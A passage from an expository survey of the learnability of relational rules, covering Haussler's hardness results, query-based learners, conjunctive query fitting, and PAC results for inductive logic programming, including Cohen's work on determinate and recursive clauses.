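Valiant's positive result of 1985 is consistent with all of this because it limits the number of conditions per conjunction. With 100 attributes and one variable, there are 166,751 conjunctions that require at most three attributes, and a computer can go through them all. There are about 10³⁰ conjunctions of any length. The rule that solves a satisfiability puzzle can need as many conditions as the puzzle has variables, and a list of short conjunctions won't contain a rule that long. Valiant's class is larger in another respect, since it allows "or"s of thousands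 of conjunctions and Haussler's allows only single conjunctions.

### Predicting without finding the rule

Theorem 1 leaves a learner free to predict well with some other kind of hypothesis, and for small scenes this is possible. Number the two objects of each scene 1 and 2 in any order. The rule "there is an object with p-true and q-false" then becomes an ordinary formula without objects:

(p-true₁ and q-false₁) or (p-true₂ and q-false₂).

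Multiplying it out gives an "and" of four "or"s:

(p-true₁ or p-true₂) and (p-true₁ or q-false₂) and (q-false₁ or p-true₂) and (q-false₁ or q-false₂).

However long the original rule is, each "or" has only two entries, one per way of choosing the object. In general, a rule with r variables over scenes of k objects is an "or" of c = k!/(k − r)! conjunctions, one for each way of assigning distinct objects to the variables, so it is also an "and" of "or"s with at most c entries each. The first section described this conversion for conjunctions without objects, and Pitt and Valiant credit it to Ravi Boppana. The mirror image of the elimination algorithm, which works with "or"s of up to c entries in place of short conjunctions, can learn the result without deciding which object each variable stands for.

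With 100 yes/no attributes and two objects, the table has 200 columns, or 400 possible entries counting negations, which gives 80,200 "or"s with one or two entries. The bound then requires 555,934 examples, about 250 times as many as for the rule itself. With three objects and three variables, c is 6, and there are about 6 × 10¹³ "or"s to list. This agrees with Haussler's remark that his hardness result does not cover learners with other hypothesis spaces, and that he had some positive results of this kind that were "very weak" in practice. If scenes can have any number of objects, the argument fails because c grows with the number of objects.

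The formula is also of little use for reasoning, because it refers to "object 1" and "object 2", which mean nothing outside the two-object scenes it was trained on. By contrast, "there is an object with p true and q false" can be checked in a scene of any size and used as a condition in another rule.

### Asking a teacher

Haussler avoids this difficulty by letting the learner ask *subset queries*, in which it proposes a rule and the teacher says whether every scene that satisfies the rule also satisfies the target. Haussler's Theorem 3 states that random examples and subset queries together are enough for efficient proper learning for any fixed number of objects per scene.

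The algorithm treats the first positive scene as a very specific rule. For each later positive scene that the rule does not cover, it matches the rule's objects with the scene's objects and keeps only the conditions that the matched objects share. It then asks the teacher whether the target rule covers everything the new rule covers. If the teacher says no, the algorithm tries another matching.

Suppose the target for the six scenes is "there is an object with p-true and q-false". The learner starts with the rule from scene 1, "there are two objects with all four attributes". Merging this with scene 3 gives one object with every attribute except p-true and another with every attribute except p-false, and the teacher accepts. The rule can then be matched with scene 4 in two ways. The teacher rejects the matching that gives one object with p-false and q-false and another with p-true and q-true.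 The teacher accepts the matching that gives one object with p-false and q-true and another with p-true and q-false. This establishes that p and q have opposite values. One of the two matchings with scene 2 then gives the target rule, and the teacher's answer about it settles which variable is true.

The target describes objects in both the current rule and the new scene, so matching those that play the same part always preserves every condition of the target. The current rule is never more general than the target, so it never accepts a scene that the target rejects, and the basic algorithm needs no negative examples. The algorithm asks at most k! questions per positive scene with k objects, which is 2 for two objects and 720 for six.

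The teacher has in effect solved the satisfiability puzzle for the learner, and must already know a good deal about the rule to say reliably whether every case that fits a description is a case of revenge. Haussler knew of no way to cope with wrong answers. He left open whether the learner could use a simpler question, the *membership query*, in which it invents a scene and the teacher only labels it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defined these kinds of question and noted that the simpler one is not always easier to use. It may be hard for a program that learns to recognise tumours to make up a realistic X-ray, and a general question might suit the expert better.

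*Learning Function-Free Horn Expressions* (Khardon, 1998) extended Haussler's positive result from one rule to a set of rules. A *Horn rule* has the form "if these conditions hold, then this relation holds", and "function-free" excludes terms such as "the mother of x". An example is now a whole scene, and it is positive if it contains no exception to any rule. Besides membership queries, the learner can ask *equivalence queries*, in which it proposes a complete set of rules and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a scene that the set classifies wrongly.

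If the revenge rule is one of the targets, the teacher might return a scene in which Bob insulted Joe, Sue and Joe like each other, and nobody took revenge. The learner turns all these facts into conditions and tries each missing fact as the conclusion. One condition, that Joe likes Sue, is unnecessary. Later the teacher returns a scene in which Ann insulted Tom, Kim likes Tom, Ann likes Kim, and again nobody took revenge. If the learner matches Bob with Ann, Joe with Tom and Sue with Kim and keeps only the shared facts, the remaining conditions are exactly "x insulted y and z likes y". The learner is not given the right matching, so it tries several and uses membership queries to check whether the merged scene still breaks a rule.

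The number of questions is polynomial in the number of rules, the number of relations and the size of the scenes, but it grows with r^r, where r is the number of variables per rule. The running time grows with n^r for scenes of n objects. For the revenge rule, which has three variables, and scenes of 20 people, r^r is 27 and n^r is 8,000. With eight variables they are about 17 million and 26 billion. Khardon's lower bound on the number of questions is proportional to (number of rules) × (number of relations) × r^a for relations of arity a, which shows that only the dependence on r leaves much room for improvement. If different variables must stand for different objects, as in Haussler's setting, the number of equivalence queries does not contain the factor r^r. The rules can be long if they reuse the same few variables. One rule's conclusion can also be another's condition, because the scenes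 show all the relations.

Random examples can replace equivalence queries, which seem unrealistic. Angluin's learner tests its i-th proposal on (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2) random examples and treats any disagreement as the teacher's counterexample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 37 examples and the tenth takes 100. But when the target is a set of rules, random examples may teach the learner nothing. If the revenge rule has no exceptions in the world, random scenes never break it, and a learner that proposes no rules passes every test. The learner then needs someone to judge scenes that do not occur.

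### Rules as database queries

Haussler's and Kietz's proofs require a vocabulary that grows with the problem, but Ten Cate and colleagues show that long rules are also hard to find with a small, fixed vocabulary. Database theorists call a conjunction with "there is" in front a *conjunctive query*. Here, different variables may stand for the same object, and a query can require facts to be present but not absent. One relation R of arity 2 and one property P are enough to make the problem hard, even for *path queries*, which follow a chain of R-links from a given object and require P at some of the steps.

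The proof works like Haussler's, but with steps along a chain in place of attributes. For the puzzle above, each chain has four steps, one for each of p-true, p-false, q-true and q-false, and a step has P if the object the chain copies has that attribute. One object starts two chains that copy the objects of scene 3, another starts two that copy scene 4, and a third starts one chain for scene 5 and one for scene 6, so the database has 27 objects in all. The first two objects are positive examples and the third is negative. Any query that fits these labels solves the puzzle. Proper learning is therefore hard (unless RP = NP) even if all the examples come from one database, as they would if a user marked some entries in a table and asked for a query that picks them out.

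When queries can be any length, the shortest one that fits the examples can also be enormous. Ten Cate and colleagues construct objects whose R-links lead into a loop and reach P only after m, 2m, 3m and so on steps. Suppose the positive examples use the first ten prime numbers for m, and the negative example is an object whose only link is to itself. A fitting query must then follow a chain whose length is divisible by all ten primes, so it needs at least 6,469,693,230 links for eleven examples in a database of 259 objects. According to *Extremal Fitting Problems for Conjunctive Queries* (2022), deciding whether any conjunctive query fits is coNExpTime-complete. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whereas NP-completeness would rule one out only under an unproved assumption.

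Ten Cate and colleagues report that William Cohen proved in the 1990s, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient learner can predict path queries of unlimited length either, even with a fixed vocabulary. The conversion to "or"s with few entries doesn't help, because each further step along the path adds a variable.

Questions help in this setting too, and membership queries are enough. Given a scene in which Sue takes revenge on Bob, the learner deletes the recorded facts one at a time and asks whether the label would stay the same. Sue would still have taken revenge if he had not been called Bob, so the learner drops the name. She would not have done so if she didn't like Joe, so it keeps that fact. For the story in the first section, with the revenge itself left out, five questions reduce the scene to "x insulted y and z likes y". One scene may not be enough, for example if Joe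 likes himself and takes his own revenge, because then y and z are the same person. The learner therefore combines the reduced scene with the next positive one, pairing up their objects in every possible way, and deletes facts again. The reduced scene never has more facts than the target query has conditions, so the method is efficient. It also works for "or"s of conjunctive queries. This answers Haussler's question for rules that only require facts to be present.

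This method guarantees only an approximately correct rule. Ten Cate and Dalmau (2020), in *Conjunctive Queries*, worked out when membership queries alone can identify the rule exactly. This is possible if every cycle in the pattern of variables passes through one of the variables that the example marks. The revenge rule has no cycles, so a learner can identify it exactly. The rule "x knows someone who belongs to a ring of three people, each of whom admires the next" has a cycle that avoids x, and no finite set of labelled scenes distinguishes it from all other conjunctive queries.

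Without a teacher, the learner's remaining option is to use more computing time. It can go through all conjunctive queries in order of length and output the shortest that fits, which takes only polynomially many examples. But ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *Extremal Fitting CQs do not Generalize*, prove that a learner needs more than polynomially many examples if it always outputs the most specific fitting query, or if it outputs the most general one whenever one exists. The most specific query combines all the positive scenes, so ten scenes with ten objects each can produce a query with 10¹⁰ variables, which is closer to a stored sample than to a rule. In Haussler's setting, where a rule has at most k variables, the most specific rule does not cause this problem.

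Searching by length is practical for some restricted classes, because programs that solve satisfiability problems have become very good. These methods translate learning into satisfiability, the reverse of the reduction Haussler used to show that learning is hard. They are now used for *description logics*, languages for defining categories in terms of relations. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (2025) again rules out efficient PAC learning under standard assumptions, so it investigates which slower algorithms can learn from few examples. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (2026) proves that one algorithm cannot, even though it fits every sample.

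The plain search for conjunctive queries takes time roughly equal to the size of the data raised to the length of the target rule. Ten Cate and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm exists whose running time is a fixed polynomial in the size of the data, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the rule's length. If one does, long rules would still take a long time to learn, but the power to which the data size is raised would not increase with the length of the rule.

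## 1992–1995: which logic programs can be learned

Haussler's learner used only labelled scenes. In the early 1990s researchers began to build programs that learn rules from examples together with given facts and definitions, a field they called *inductive logic programming*. *Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton and De Raedt, 1994) introduces it with a small family. The learner is given the facts that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice. It is also told that a grandfather is the father of a parent, but it has no definition of "parent". These facts and definitions are its *background knowledge*. The positive examples are that Henry is the grandfather of John and Alice, and the negative examples are that John is not Henry's grandfather and Alice is not John's grandfather. The learner must find a rule that, together with the background knowledge, implies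 all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. One such rule is that someone's mother is their parent.

The output is a *logic program*, a set of *clauses*. Each clause has the same form as Khardon's Horn rules, in which one relation holds if certain conditions hold. Several clauses may share a conclusion, which then holds if the conditions of any one of them hold. The conclusion of one clause may also be a condition in another.

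According to Muggleton and De Raedt, the early systems GOLEM and FOIL could learn the quicksort sorting method from as few as six or ten examples. Gennaro (1994), in *PAC-Learning PROLOG clauses with or without errors*, reports that GOLEM predicted which positions in a protein belong to a helix with 81% accuracy on new cases, compared with 76% for the best earlier method, a neural network. These systems came with no guarantees, and theorists set out to find which kinds of program a learner could provably learn.

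### One father, several sisters

The most useful restriction came from GOLEM itself. Consider the clause for a grandmother on the father's side:

Grandmother(x, y) if there is a z such that Mother(x, z) and Father(z, y).

Suppose Ann has two sons, Bob and Charlie. If a computer checks the conditions from left to right with Ann as x, it may have to try both sons as z. If the conditions are reversed, it first looks up y's only father and then checks whether x is his mother. A condition is *determinate* if, once the earlier variables have values, at most one choice of values for its new variables makes it true. In a *determinate clause*, every condition is determinate in the order written. No order makes "y has a sister who is a doctor" determinate, because the sister may be any of several people.

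The *depth* of a variable is the number of steps needed to reach it from the conclusion. Variables in the conclusion have depth 0, y's father has depth 1, and his mother has depth 2 unless she appears in the conclusion, as in the grandmother clause. The depth of a clause is the depth of its deepest variable.

Haussler's problem was hard because the learner did not know which object plays which part. In a determinate clause the learner does know, because the example gives the objects in the conclusion and those objects determine all the others. The revenge rule is not determinate, because a person can insult several people.

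Determinacy also limits the size of clauses formed by merging examples. GOLEM forms clauses by combining positive examples and keeping what they have in common. In general, the combined clause can grow exponentially with the number of examples. Gennaro reports a proof by GOLEM's designers, Stephen Muggleton and Cao Feng, that for determinate clauses of bounded depth, the combined clause's size does not depend on the number of examples.

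### From a clause to a table

Because each variable in a determinate clause has only one possible value, a learner can turn the search for such a clause into an ordinary problem about yes/no attributes, which is called *propositionalisation*. William Cohen's *Pac-Learning Recursive Logic Programs: Efficient Algorithms* (1995) illustrates this with family relations. The examples are pairs (x, y), and the background knowledge gives everyone's mother, father and sex.

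At depth 1, a clause can refer to six people: x, y and their four parents. The available conditions are that one of the six is male or female, which makes 12, and that two of them are the same person, which makes 15. The table therefore has 27 columns, and Cohen proves that every determinate clause of this depth is equivalent to a conjunction of some of them. Suppose the target relation is "x is y's brother". Tom and Kim are the children of Ann and Joe, and Max and Leo are the sons of Tom and Sue. Some of the columns are:

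| Pair (x, y) | x male | y female | same mother | same father | x is y's father | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, Kim | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | positive |
| Max, Leo | yes | no | yes | yes | no | positive |
| Kim, Tom | no | no | yes | yes | no | negative |
| Tom, Max | yes | no | no | no | yes | negative |

The learner keeps the columns that are true in every positive example. The example of Tom and Kim leaves eight of the 27 columns, and that of Max and Leo removes "y female". Four of the remaining seven hold for everybody, since mothers are female and fathers are male. The other three are "x male", "same mother" and "same father", which together define a brother. This definition also counts every man as his own brother, because the table has no column for "x and y are different people". To exclude that case, the user must add such a column, since the learner can't create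 one.

A clause may use any subset of the 27 columns, so there are 2²⁷ possible clauses, and for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 218 examples. At depth 2, which includes the grandparents, there are 14 people and 119 columns, and the bound rises to 855 examples. For any fixed depth, the number of columns is polynomial in the number of relations, so a single determinate clause of bounded depth is learnable however many conditions it has.

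### Several clauses

Most relations need more than one clause. A full definition of "grandmother" needs one for each side of the family. In the table, two clauses with the same conclusion become an "or" of two conjunctions. Pitt and Valiant showed that nobody can expect to find such an "or" efficiently for arbitrary distributions.

Džeroski, Muggleton and Russell (1992), in *PAC-Learnability of Determinate Logic Programs*, avoided this obstacle by restricting the distributions. They proved that definitions with a fixed number k of determinate, non-recursive clauses of bounded depth are learnable under *simple distributions*, a family that includes every computable distribution. But Gennaro points out that the method requires training examples drawn from a special "universal" distribution, which is generally not computable. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable algorithm.

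Gennaro's own solution lets the learner output more clauses than the target has. Avrim Blum and Mona Singh had found an algorithm that learns an "or" of k conjunctions over n attributes under any distribution and outputs an "or" of at most about n^(k−1) conjunctions. For two clauses over the 27 columns, the learned program would have a few dozen clauses. The output is still a logic program, so its rules can be chained, although this is not proper learning in the strict sense.

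Limiting the length of clauses can also make definitions learnable. Džeroski, Muggleton and Russell (1993), in *Learnability of Constrained Logic Programs*, showed that definitions made of *constrained* clauses with at most k conditions each are learnable under any distribution. A constrained clause has no variables beyond those in its conclusion, as in "x is y's father if x is y's parent and x is male". In the table, such a definition is a k-DNF formula, which the elimination algorithm learns. The theorem is narrower in one respect than Valiant's of 1985, which allowed additional variables under "there is". Inductive logic programming adds the option of using a background program to define the relations in the conditions.

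### Clusters of conditions

Cohen (1994), in *Pac-Learning Nondeterminate Clauses*, found a way to allow relations such as "sister", which can link a person to several others, as well as relations such as "father", which links a person to only one. For example, the condition "x has a sister who is a doctor, and x has a neighbour who owns a dog" is true exactly when each half is true separately, because no part of it mentions both the sister and the neighbour. A learner can therefore treat each half as one column of a table.

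Two new variables belong to the same group if they occur in the same condition or are linked by a chain of shared conditions. The conditions that contain a group's variables form a *locale*, and the *locality* of a clause is the number of conditions in its largest locale. In Gennaro's example clause, x and y are cousins of the same age if v is x's father, z is y's father, v and z are siblings, a is x's age, and a is y's age. The first three conditions form one locale and the last two form another, so the locality is 3.

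Cohen proved that non-recursive clauses of bounded locality are learnable, however many locales they have. The learner lists every possible locale up to the given size, tests each one on every example to get a column of results, and looks for a conjunction of these columns. Gennaro gives an upper bound on the number of columns. For ten relations of arity 2, two variables in the conclusion and locality 2, the bound is (10 × 6²)² = 129,600. One of these columns corresponds to the condition of the revenge rule, "there is a y such that x insulted y and z likes y".

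Every determinate clause of bounded depth is equivalent to a clause of bounded locality. The clause "x's mother is a doctor, is rich and is left-handed" puts all its conditions into one locale, which grows with the description. But since x has only one mother, the clause can be rewritten as "x has a mother who is a doctor, x has a mother who is rich, and x has a mother who is left-handed", where each part has locality 2. This doesn't work for sisters, because one sister may be the doctor and another the rich one. A long description of one person who is not uniquely determined therefore remains outside the class of bounded-locality clauses.

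### Long descriptions of an unknown person

The class excludes such descriptions for good reason. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning One-Clause Logic Programs* (1993), Cohen proved that clauses with one new variable and any number of conditions are exactly as hard to predict as unrestricted DNF formulas.

He used Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth's method for showing that one class of rules, B, is at least as hard to predict as another, A. The method requires a fast way to translate examples of A into examples for B. For every rule in A, there must also be a rule of similar length in B that gives the translated examples the same labels. Anyone with a learner for B can then predict A by translating the training examples, running the learner, and translating each new case before asking for its label. The matching rule in B must exist, but there need not be a way to compute it.

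Take the DNF formula "(a and b) or (not a and c)". The translated example is a fact about the three values of a, b and c, and the matching clause is

P(a, b, c) if there is a y such that True₁(a, y), True₁(b, y), False₂(a, y) and True₂(c, y).

Here y is 1 or 2, the number of one of the two conjunctions. The background facts make True₁(v, y) hold if v is 1 or y is not 1, so it restricts v only when y = 1. False₂(v, y) holds if v is 0 or y is not 2, and the other two relations work the same way. With y = 1, the last two conditions hold automatically and the first two require a and b to be 1. With y = 2, the first two hold automatically and the last two require a to be 0 and c to be 1. "There is a y" therefore acts as "or". The translation needs twelve background facts for this formula and 39,800 for one with a hundred conjunctions, but the clause never needs a second new variable.

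The translation also works in the other direction if the number of new variables is fixed. The learner can write out every assignment of objects to the new variables and join the results with "or", much as one can multiply out Haussler's rules for small scenes.

So the revenge rule "people suffer revenge if they insulted someone who is ...", with a description of unlimited length, is as hard to predict as DNF. Kietz's theorem had shown only that the rule itself is hard to find. In 1993 nobody knew whether DNF was learnable, so Cohen could say only that showing it was would require a major advance. The later evidence that DNF is hard to learn is also evidence that these clauses are.

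If the number of new variables can grow as well, a clause can describe a large group of people who all know one another. Checking such a clause against a scene is NP-complete, and Gennaro cites Robert Schapire's result that a class containing an NP-complete condition is not predictable. All the new variables in this example have depth 1, so bounding depth without requiring determinacy is not enough to guarantee predictability.

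### Deep clauses

Determinacy without bounded depth isn't enough either. Cohen's 1993 paper uses eleven background facts: four list the values of "and", four those of "or", two those of "not", and one states that 1 is true. A condition such as And(p, q, r), where r is the result of applying "and" to p and q, is determinate because p and q fix r. A clause can therefore evaluate a logic circuit gate by gate, with a new variable for each gate's output, and the clause is as deep as the circuit.

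Kearns and Valiant had shown that predicting circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of inputs is as hard as breaking ciphers, so the same is true of determinate clauses of logarithmic depth. In 1992 Michael Kharitonov proved the stronger result that such circuits are hard to predict even when all inputs are equally likely, so a convenient distribution probably won't help.

Cohen concludes that the running time of any learner must grow faster than exponentially with the depth. A learner that took 2^d steps at depth d would take only n steps at depth log₂ n, which would break the ciphers. The table shows why running time grows so quickly with depth. With ten inputs and the relations And, Or and Not, there are 220 variables at depth 1, about 97,000 at depth 2 and about 19 billion at depth 3.

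### Recursion

A clause is *recursive* if the relation in its conclusion also occurs among its conditions. For example, "x is a maternal ancestor of y if x is a maternal ancestor of y's mother" is recursive. It needs a *base case*, here that mothers are maternal ancestors of their children. The recursive condition is *closed* because it introduces no new variable. The variable m, for y's mother, already appears in the earlier condition Mother(m, y). The clause is also determinate and has depth 1.

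Recursion makes learning harder because the learner sees labels for some pairs of people and has to work out the intermediate conclusions. Džeroski and colleagues extended their 1992 theorem to recursive definitions by letting the learner ask a teacher questions such as "Is Eve an ancestor of Sue?" and "Who are Sue's ancestors?". But Cohen's 1995 paper shows that an algorithm of this kind can produce a clause that doesn't cover the example from which it was built.

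Cohen illustrates this with a program that joins two lists, but a family tree also works as an example. Max's mother is Sue, Sue's mother is Ann, and Ann's mother is Eve. The learner is given the example that Eve is a maternal ancestor of Max, and its list of possible conditions includes "y is male", which is true of Max. The teacher confirms that Eve is a maternal ancestor of Sue, so the recursive condition is also true, and the learner keeps both. Its clause is now "x is a maternal ancestor of y if y is male and x is a maternal ancestor of y's mother". Applying this clause to Max requires first deriving that Eve is a maternal ancestor of Sue, which fails because Sue isn't male.

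Cohen's solution, *forced simulation*, needs no teacher for the intermediate steps. The learner

1. guesses the recursive condition and adds it to the full list of possible conditions;
2. runs this overlong clause on a positive example and deletes every condition that fails;
3. moves on to the pair in the recursive condition and does the same there, until it reaches a known base case;
4. discards its guess and tries another if the shortened clause accepts a negative example.

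In the family, "y is male" remains after the step about Max and is dropped at the step about Sue. The next pair, Eve and Ann, is a base case, so the simulation stops. The six people of depth 1 give only 6 × 6 = 36 possible recursive conditions to guess.

This works because, for a given guess, the clause is closed and determinate, so every version of it visits the same sequence of pairs. A condition that fails on any of these pairs before the base case cannot belong to the target and must be deleted. N people form only N² pairs, so the sequence must eventually end or repeat. Cohen proves that the method identifies the clause exactly if a teacher supplies counterexamples to wrong proposals. Random examples can replace the teacher, as in Angluin's argument, so a single closed recursive clause that is determinate and has bounded depth is PAC learnable if the base case is known. The theorem also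 covers clauses with several recursive conditions, such as the two in quicksort, as long as their number is fixed.

### Just beyond a single recursive clause

Cohen's companion paper, *Pac-Learning Recursive Logic Programs: Negative Results*, shows that little more can be learned. If the learner must find both the base clause and the recursive clause, the problem is exactly as hard as learning DNF. The proof adapts the translation of "(a and b) or (not a and c)". The recursive clause "P(y) if z is the number after y and P(z)" moves from y = 1 to y = 2, and the base clause tests conjunction number y. The "or" now comes from recursion instead of from "there is a y".

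The difficulty disappears if a teacher says which positive examples the base clause covers. Cohen suggests that a simple convention can often replace the teacher. Most programs that process lists stop when the list is empty or has one element left, so the learner can try a few stopping rules in turn.

Learning programs with two recursive clauses is also as hard as learning DNF, even if the base case is known. A determinate definition of ancestor needs two such clauses, one for ancestors through the mother and one for ancestors through the father. This particular program is short enough to find by searching through all small programs, but the theorem concerns a class in which each clause may have any number of the conditions available in the data.

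Learning programs with an unlimited number of recursive clauses is as hard as breaking ciphers. Each clause can encode one step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and Kearns and Valiant had shown that predicting the behavior of Turing machines with a small memory would make it possible to break RSA. Non-recursive clauses of bounded locality are learnable, but a single recursive clause of bounded locality can imitate any finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once), and finite automata are equally hard to predict.

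Cohen's 1993 paper states that recursive determinate clauses of bounded depth are as hard to learn as ciphers are to break, even if the program has only one clause. This seems to contradict the positive results for single clauses, but the clause in Cohen's proof has one recursive condition for every combination of an input position, an input bit and a state of the machine's memory and controls. By Cohen's count, a machine with ten control states and 16-bit inputs has 10,240 such states, so the clause has 327,680 recursive conditions.

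Each recursive condition corresponds to one possible step of the machine. If the machine is in the right situation for that step, the condition is true exactly when the machine accepts from the next state. Otherwise the condition refers to the accepting state and is true by a known fact. The whole conjunction therefore depends only on the step the machine actually takes. The positive theorem of 1995 fixes the number of recursive conditions in advance, which excludes this construction.

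### Whole scenes as examples

All these results assume that an example is a labelled fact, such as "Eve is a maternal ancestor of Max". *First-Order jk-Clausal Theories Are PAC-Learnable* (De Raedt and Džeroski, 1994) instead uses whole scenes as examples, each with all its facts, and the target is a set of clauses that hold in every such scene. This setting is now known as *learning from interpretations*. The clauses can be more general than Horn rules, with several alternative conclusions or none, as in "nobody is both male and female". Each clause has at most k relations of size at most j, and every variable in a conclusion must also occur in a condition.

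Muggleton and De Raedt give an example with two people, Luc, who is male and human, and Lieve, who is female and human. There are 19 possible clauses with one variable and the properties male, female and human. The learner removes every clause that is false for Luc or Lieve, such as "every human is male", since Lieve is not male. Eight clauses remain. Muggleton and De Raedt list four of them: males are human, females are human, every human is male or female, and nobody is both male and female. The other four follow from these.

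This is the mirror image of the elimination algorithm. It needs only positive examples and can err only by rejecting a scene that the target allows. It starts with every rule of the allowed form and uses the scenes to remove the false ones, so unlike Khardon's learner, it can rely on random scenes.

Recursion adds no difficulty because each scene includes the intermediate facts that, when missing, make recursive programs hard to learn. For example, if a scene lists all the ancestors of everyone in it, the learner checks the ancestor clause like any other.

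Somebody must therefore record these facts, and a missing fact counts as false. Muggleton and De Raedt illustrate the effect with two birds, Tweety and Oliver, of which only Tweety is recorded as flying. A learner that only has to explain why Tweety flies may conclude that all birds fly, including Oliver, but one that treats the record as complete must reject that rule.

### The boundary, and how programs choose their restrictions

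Most of the table comes from Cohen's papers. "Bounded" means that the number is fixed in advance, and all recursive conditions are closed.

| Program to be learned | Status |
|---|---|
| One determinate clause of bounded depth | learnable |
| A bounded number of such clauses | learnable, if the output may have more clauses |
| Any number of such clauses | as hard as DNF |
| Any number of clauses with a bounded number of conditions and no new variables | learnable |
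| One clause of bounded locality | learnable |
| One clause with a bounded number of new variables and any number of conditions | as hard as DNF |
| One determinate clause of logarithmic depth | cryptographically hard |
| One determinate recursive clause of bounded depth, bounded number of recursive conditions, base case known | learnable |
| The same clause and an unknown base clause, with a teacher who identifies base cases | learnable |
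| The same pair of clauses without the teacher | at least as hard as DNF |
| Two determinate clauses of bounded depth with one recursive condition each, base case known | as hard as DNF |
| Any number of such recursive clauses | cryptographically hard |
| One determinate clause of bounded depth with any number of recursive conditions | cryptographically hard |
| One recursive clause of bounded locality | cryptographically hard |
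| Clauses with a bounded number of relations, learned from complete scenes | learnable |

Cohen concluded from the negative results that any system that seems to learn more than the theory allows must be relying on some special property of its target programs or its examples. FOIL, for instance, often learned recursive programs from complete sets of examples, containing every case up to a certain size. Random samples leave out some of these cases, and a recursive clause may depend on the missing ones.

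Restricting the class of programs can improve learning in practice. In 1993 Cohen tested FORCE2, which uses forced simulation to learn one recursive clause and one base clause. He reported in *Pac-Learning a Restricted Class of Recursive Logic Programs* that it needed fewer examples than FOIL and was more accurate on randomly chosen ones. The class covers most of the standard benchmark problems of the time, but FORCE2 must be given a limit on the length of each example's derivation and told whether an example is a base case.

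Determinacy is a property of the data, so errors can destroy it. If a database lists two mothers for Max, the table no longer has a single value for "Max's mother". Randomly flipped labels do as little harm here as in Valiant's setting, but Gennaro found that wrong background facts are much worse. The learner gets the same wrong value every time it looks up a wrong entry, and if the columns have different error rates, even a plain conjunction is unlearnable unless each rate is below 2ε. Missing entries are less serious. If at most half of each column is missing, learning a conjunction takes about twice as many examples. His calculation assumes that whether an entry is missing is unrelated to its value. If the database omitted exactly those people who are exceptions to a false rule, the learner could not detect that the rule was false.

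System builders have mostly let the user set the limits. LINUS, which Lavrač and Džeroski (1994) describe in *Weakening the language bias in LINUS*, turns relational problems into attribute tables and passes them to an ordinary learner. Muggleton's Progol, like Cohen's algorithm, starts from a most specific clause that contains every allowed condition. Progol's user declares which arguments of a relation are inputs and which are outputs. Progol also prefers short programs, and *Inverse Entailment and Progol* defends this preference theoretically, because without some assumption about which programs are likely, the class of all logic programs isn't even predictable.

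Aleph, Ashwin Srinivasan's successor to Progol, lets the user set each of the main restrictions by limiting the depth of new variables, the length of a clause and the number of solutions a condition may have. A limit of one solution makes the condition determinate. By default, Aleph allows a depth of two and up to four relations per clause, including the conclusion, which is enough for the revenge rule.

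Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021, doesn't require determinacy and can learn recursive programs. The user limits the number of variables, conditions per clause and clauses, and these limits are close to Valiant's from 1985. Popper tries programs in order of size and uses each failure to rule out others. It returns the shortest program that fits the examples, so the bound on the number of examples applies, but the search can take time exponential in the program's length.

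## 1995–2026: simple data instead of simple rules

Every positive result described so far limits the form of the rule, either the number of its conditions or the way its variables depend on one another. Another line of work limits the data instead and allows rules in *first-order logic*, a much richer language that combines relations with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all". This language can express conditions such as "x likes nobody who has insulted y". A learner can find such rules if the network of facts behind the examples is simple enough, for instance when every object has only a few links.

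### One structure and its parameters

*On learnability and predicate logic* (Maass and Turán, 1995) starts from a single *structure*, a fixed set of objects with relations and functions on them. Each example is a labelled tuple of these objects. In the paper's illustration, a database records everyone's father and mother, and the learner has to find the relation "grandparent" from labelled pairs. The formula to be learned may also mention particular objects, called *parameters*. For example, "x is a grandchild of Eve" is the formula "x is a grandchild of y" with Eve as the parameter y.

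They ask when one fixed number of examples is enough for every structure, however large. For formulas without parameters it always is, because a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many formulas of a given size. With even one parameter, this can fail. Suppose there are ten people and 1,024 clubs, one for each possible group of the ten. The formula "x is a member of y", with the club y as its parameter, can pick out any group, so its VC dimension is at least ten. With twenty people and about a million clubs, it is at least twenty. The learner therefore needs more examples as the structure grows, even though the formula has only one relation and no quantifier.

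Functions such as "the mother of z" give only one value per object, but two of them can cause the same trouble. Give every membership a card with one holder and one club. Then "there is a card whose holder is x and whose club is y" again picks out any group. Maass and Turán prove positive results for the cases that remain:

- If the vocabulary has only properties and functions of one object, a learner can identify any quantifier-free formula of bounded size with a bounded number of equivalence queries.
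- If it has properties and just one such function, a bounded number of random examples is enough for all first-order formulas of bounded size.

If "mother of" is the only function, a formula can express that x's mother has another child who has no left-handed children, which a determinate clause cannot express. But the bound on the number of examples is very large, and the theorem does not cover the time needed to find the formula.

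### Merging examples without writing out the result

Tamás Horváth and György Turán bounded the time as well, for single clauses, in *Learning logic programs with structured background knowledge* (2001). Their *product homomorphism method* merges the positive examples, as GOLEM does. In *Learning Logic Programs with Unary Partial Function Graph Background Knowledge*, Horváth, Sloan and Turán (2003) proved that a single nonrecursive clause is PAC learnable in time polynomial in the number of objects and the arity of the target. Their result applies when the background facts use one relation of arity 2 and each object has at most one outgoing link, as when every person has a link to their mother. The clause is defined over this relation. It may have any number of conditions, may name particular objects and need not be determinate.

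Suppose Eve is the mother of Ann and Sue, Ann of Bob, and Sue of Kim. In another family, Ida is the mother of Ada, who is the mother of Max and Leo. The positive examples are (Bob, Kim) and (Max, Leo). The merged graph has a node for every pair of people, and a link from one pair to another if each person in the second pair is the mother of the corresponding person in the first. The links lead from (Bob, Max) to (Ann, Ada) to (Eve, Ida), and from (Kim, Leo) to (Sue, Ada) to (Eve, Ida). The merged clause is therefore "x and y have the same maternal grandmother". It is the most specific clause that covers both examples, so if it also covers a negative example, no clause fits.

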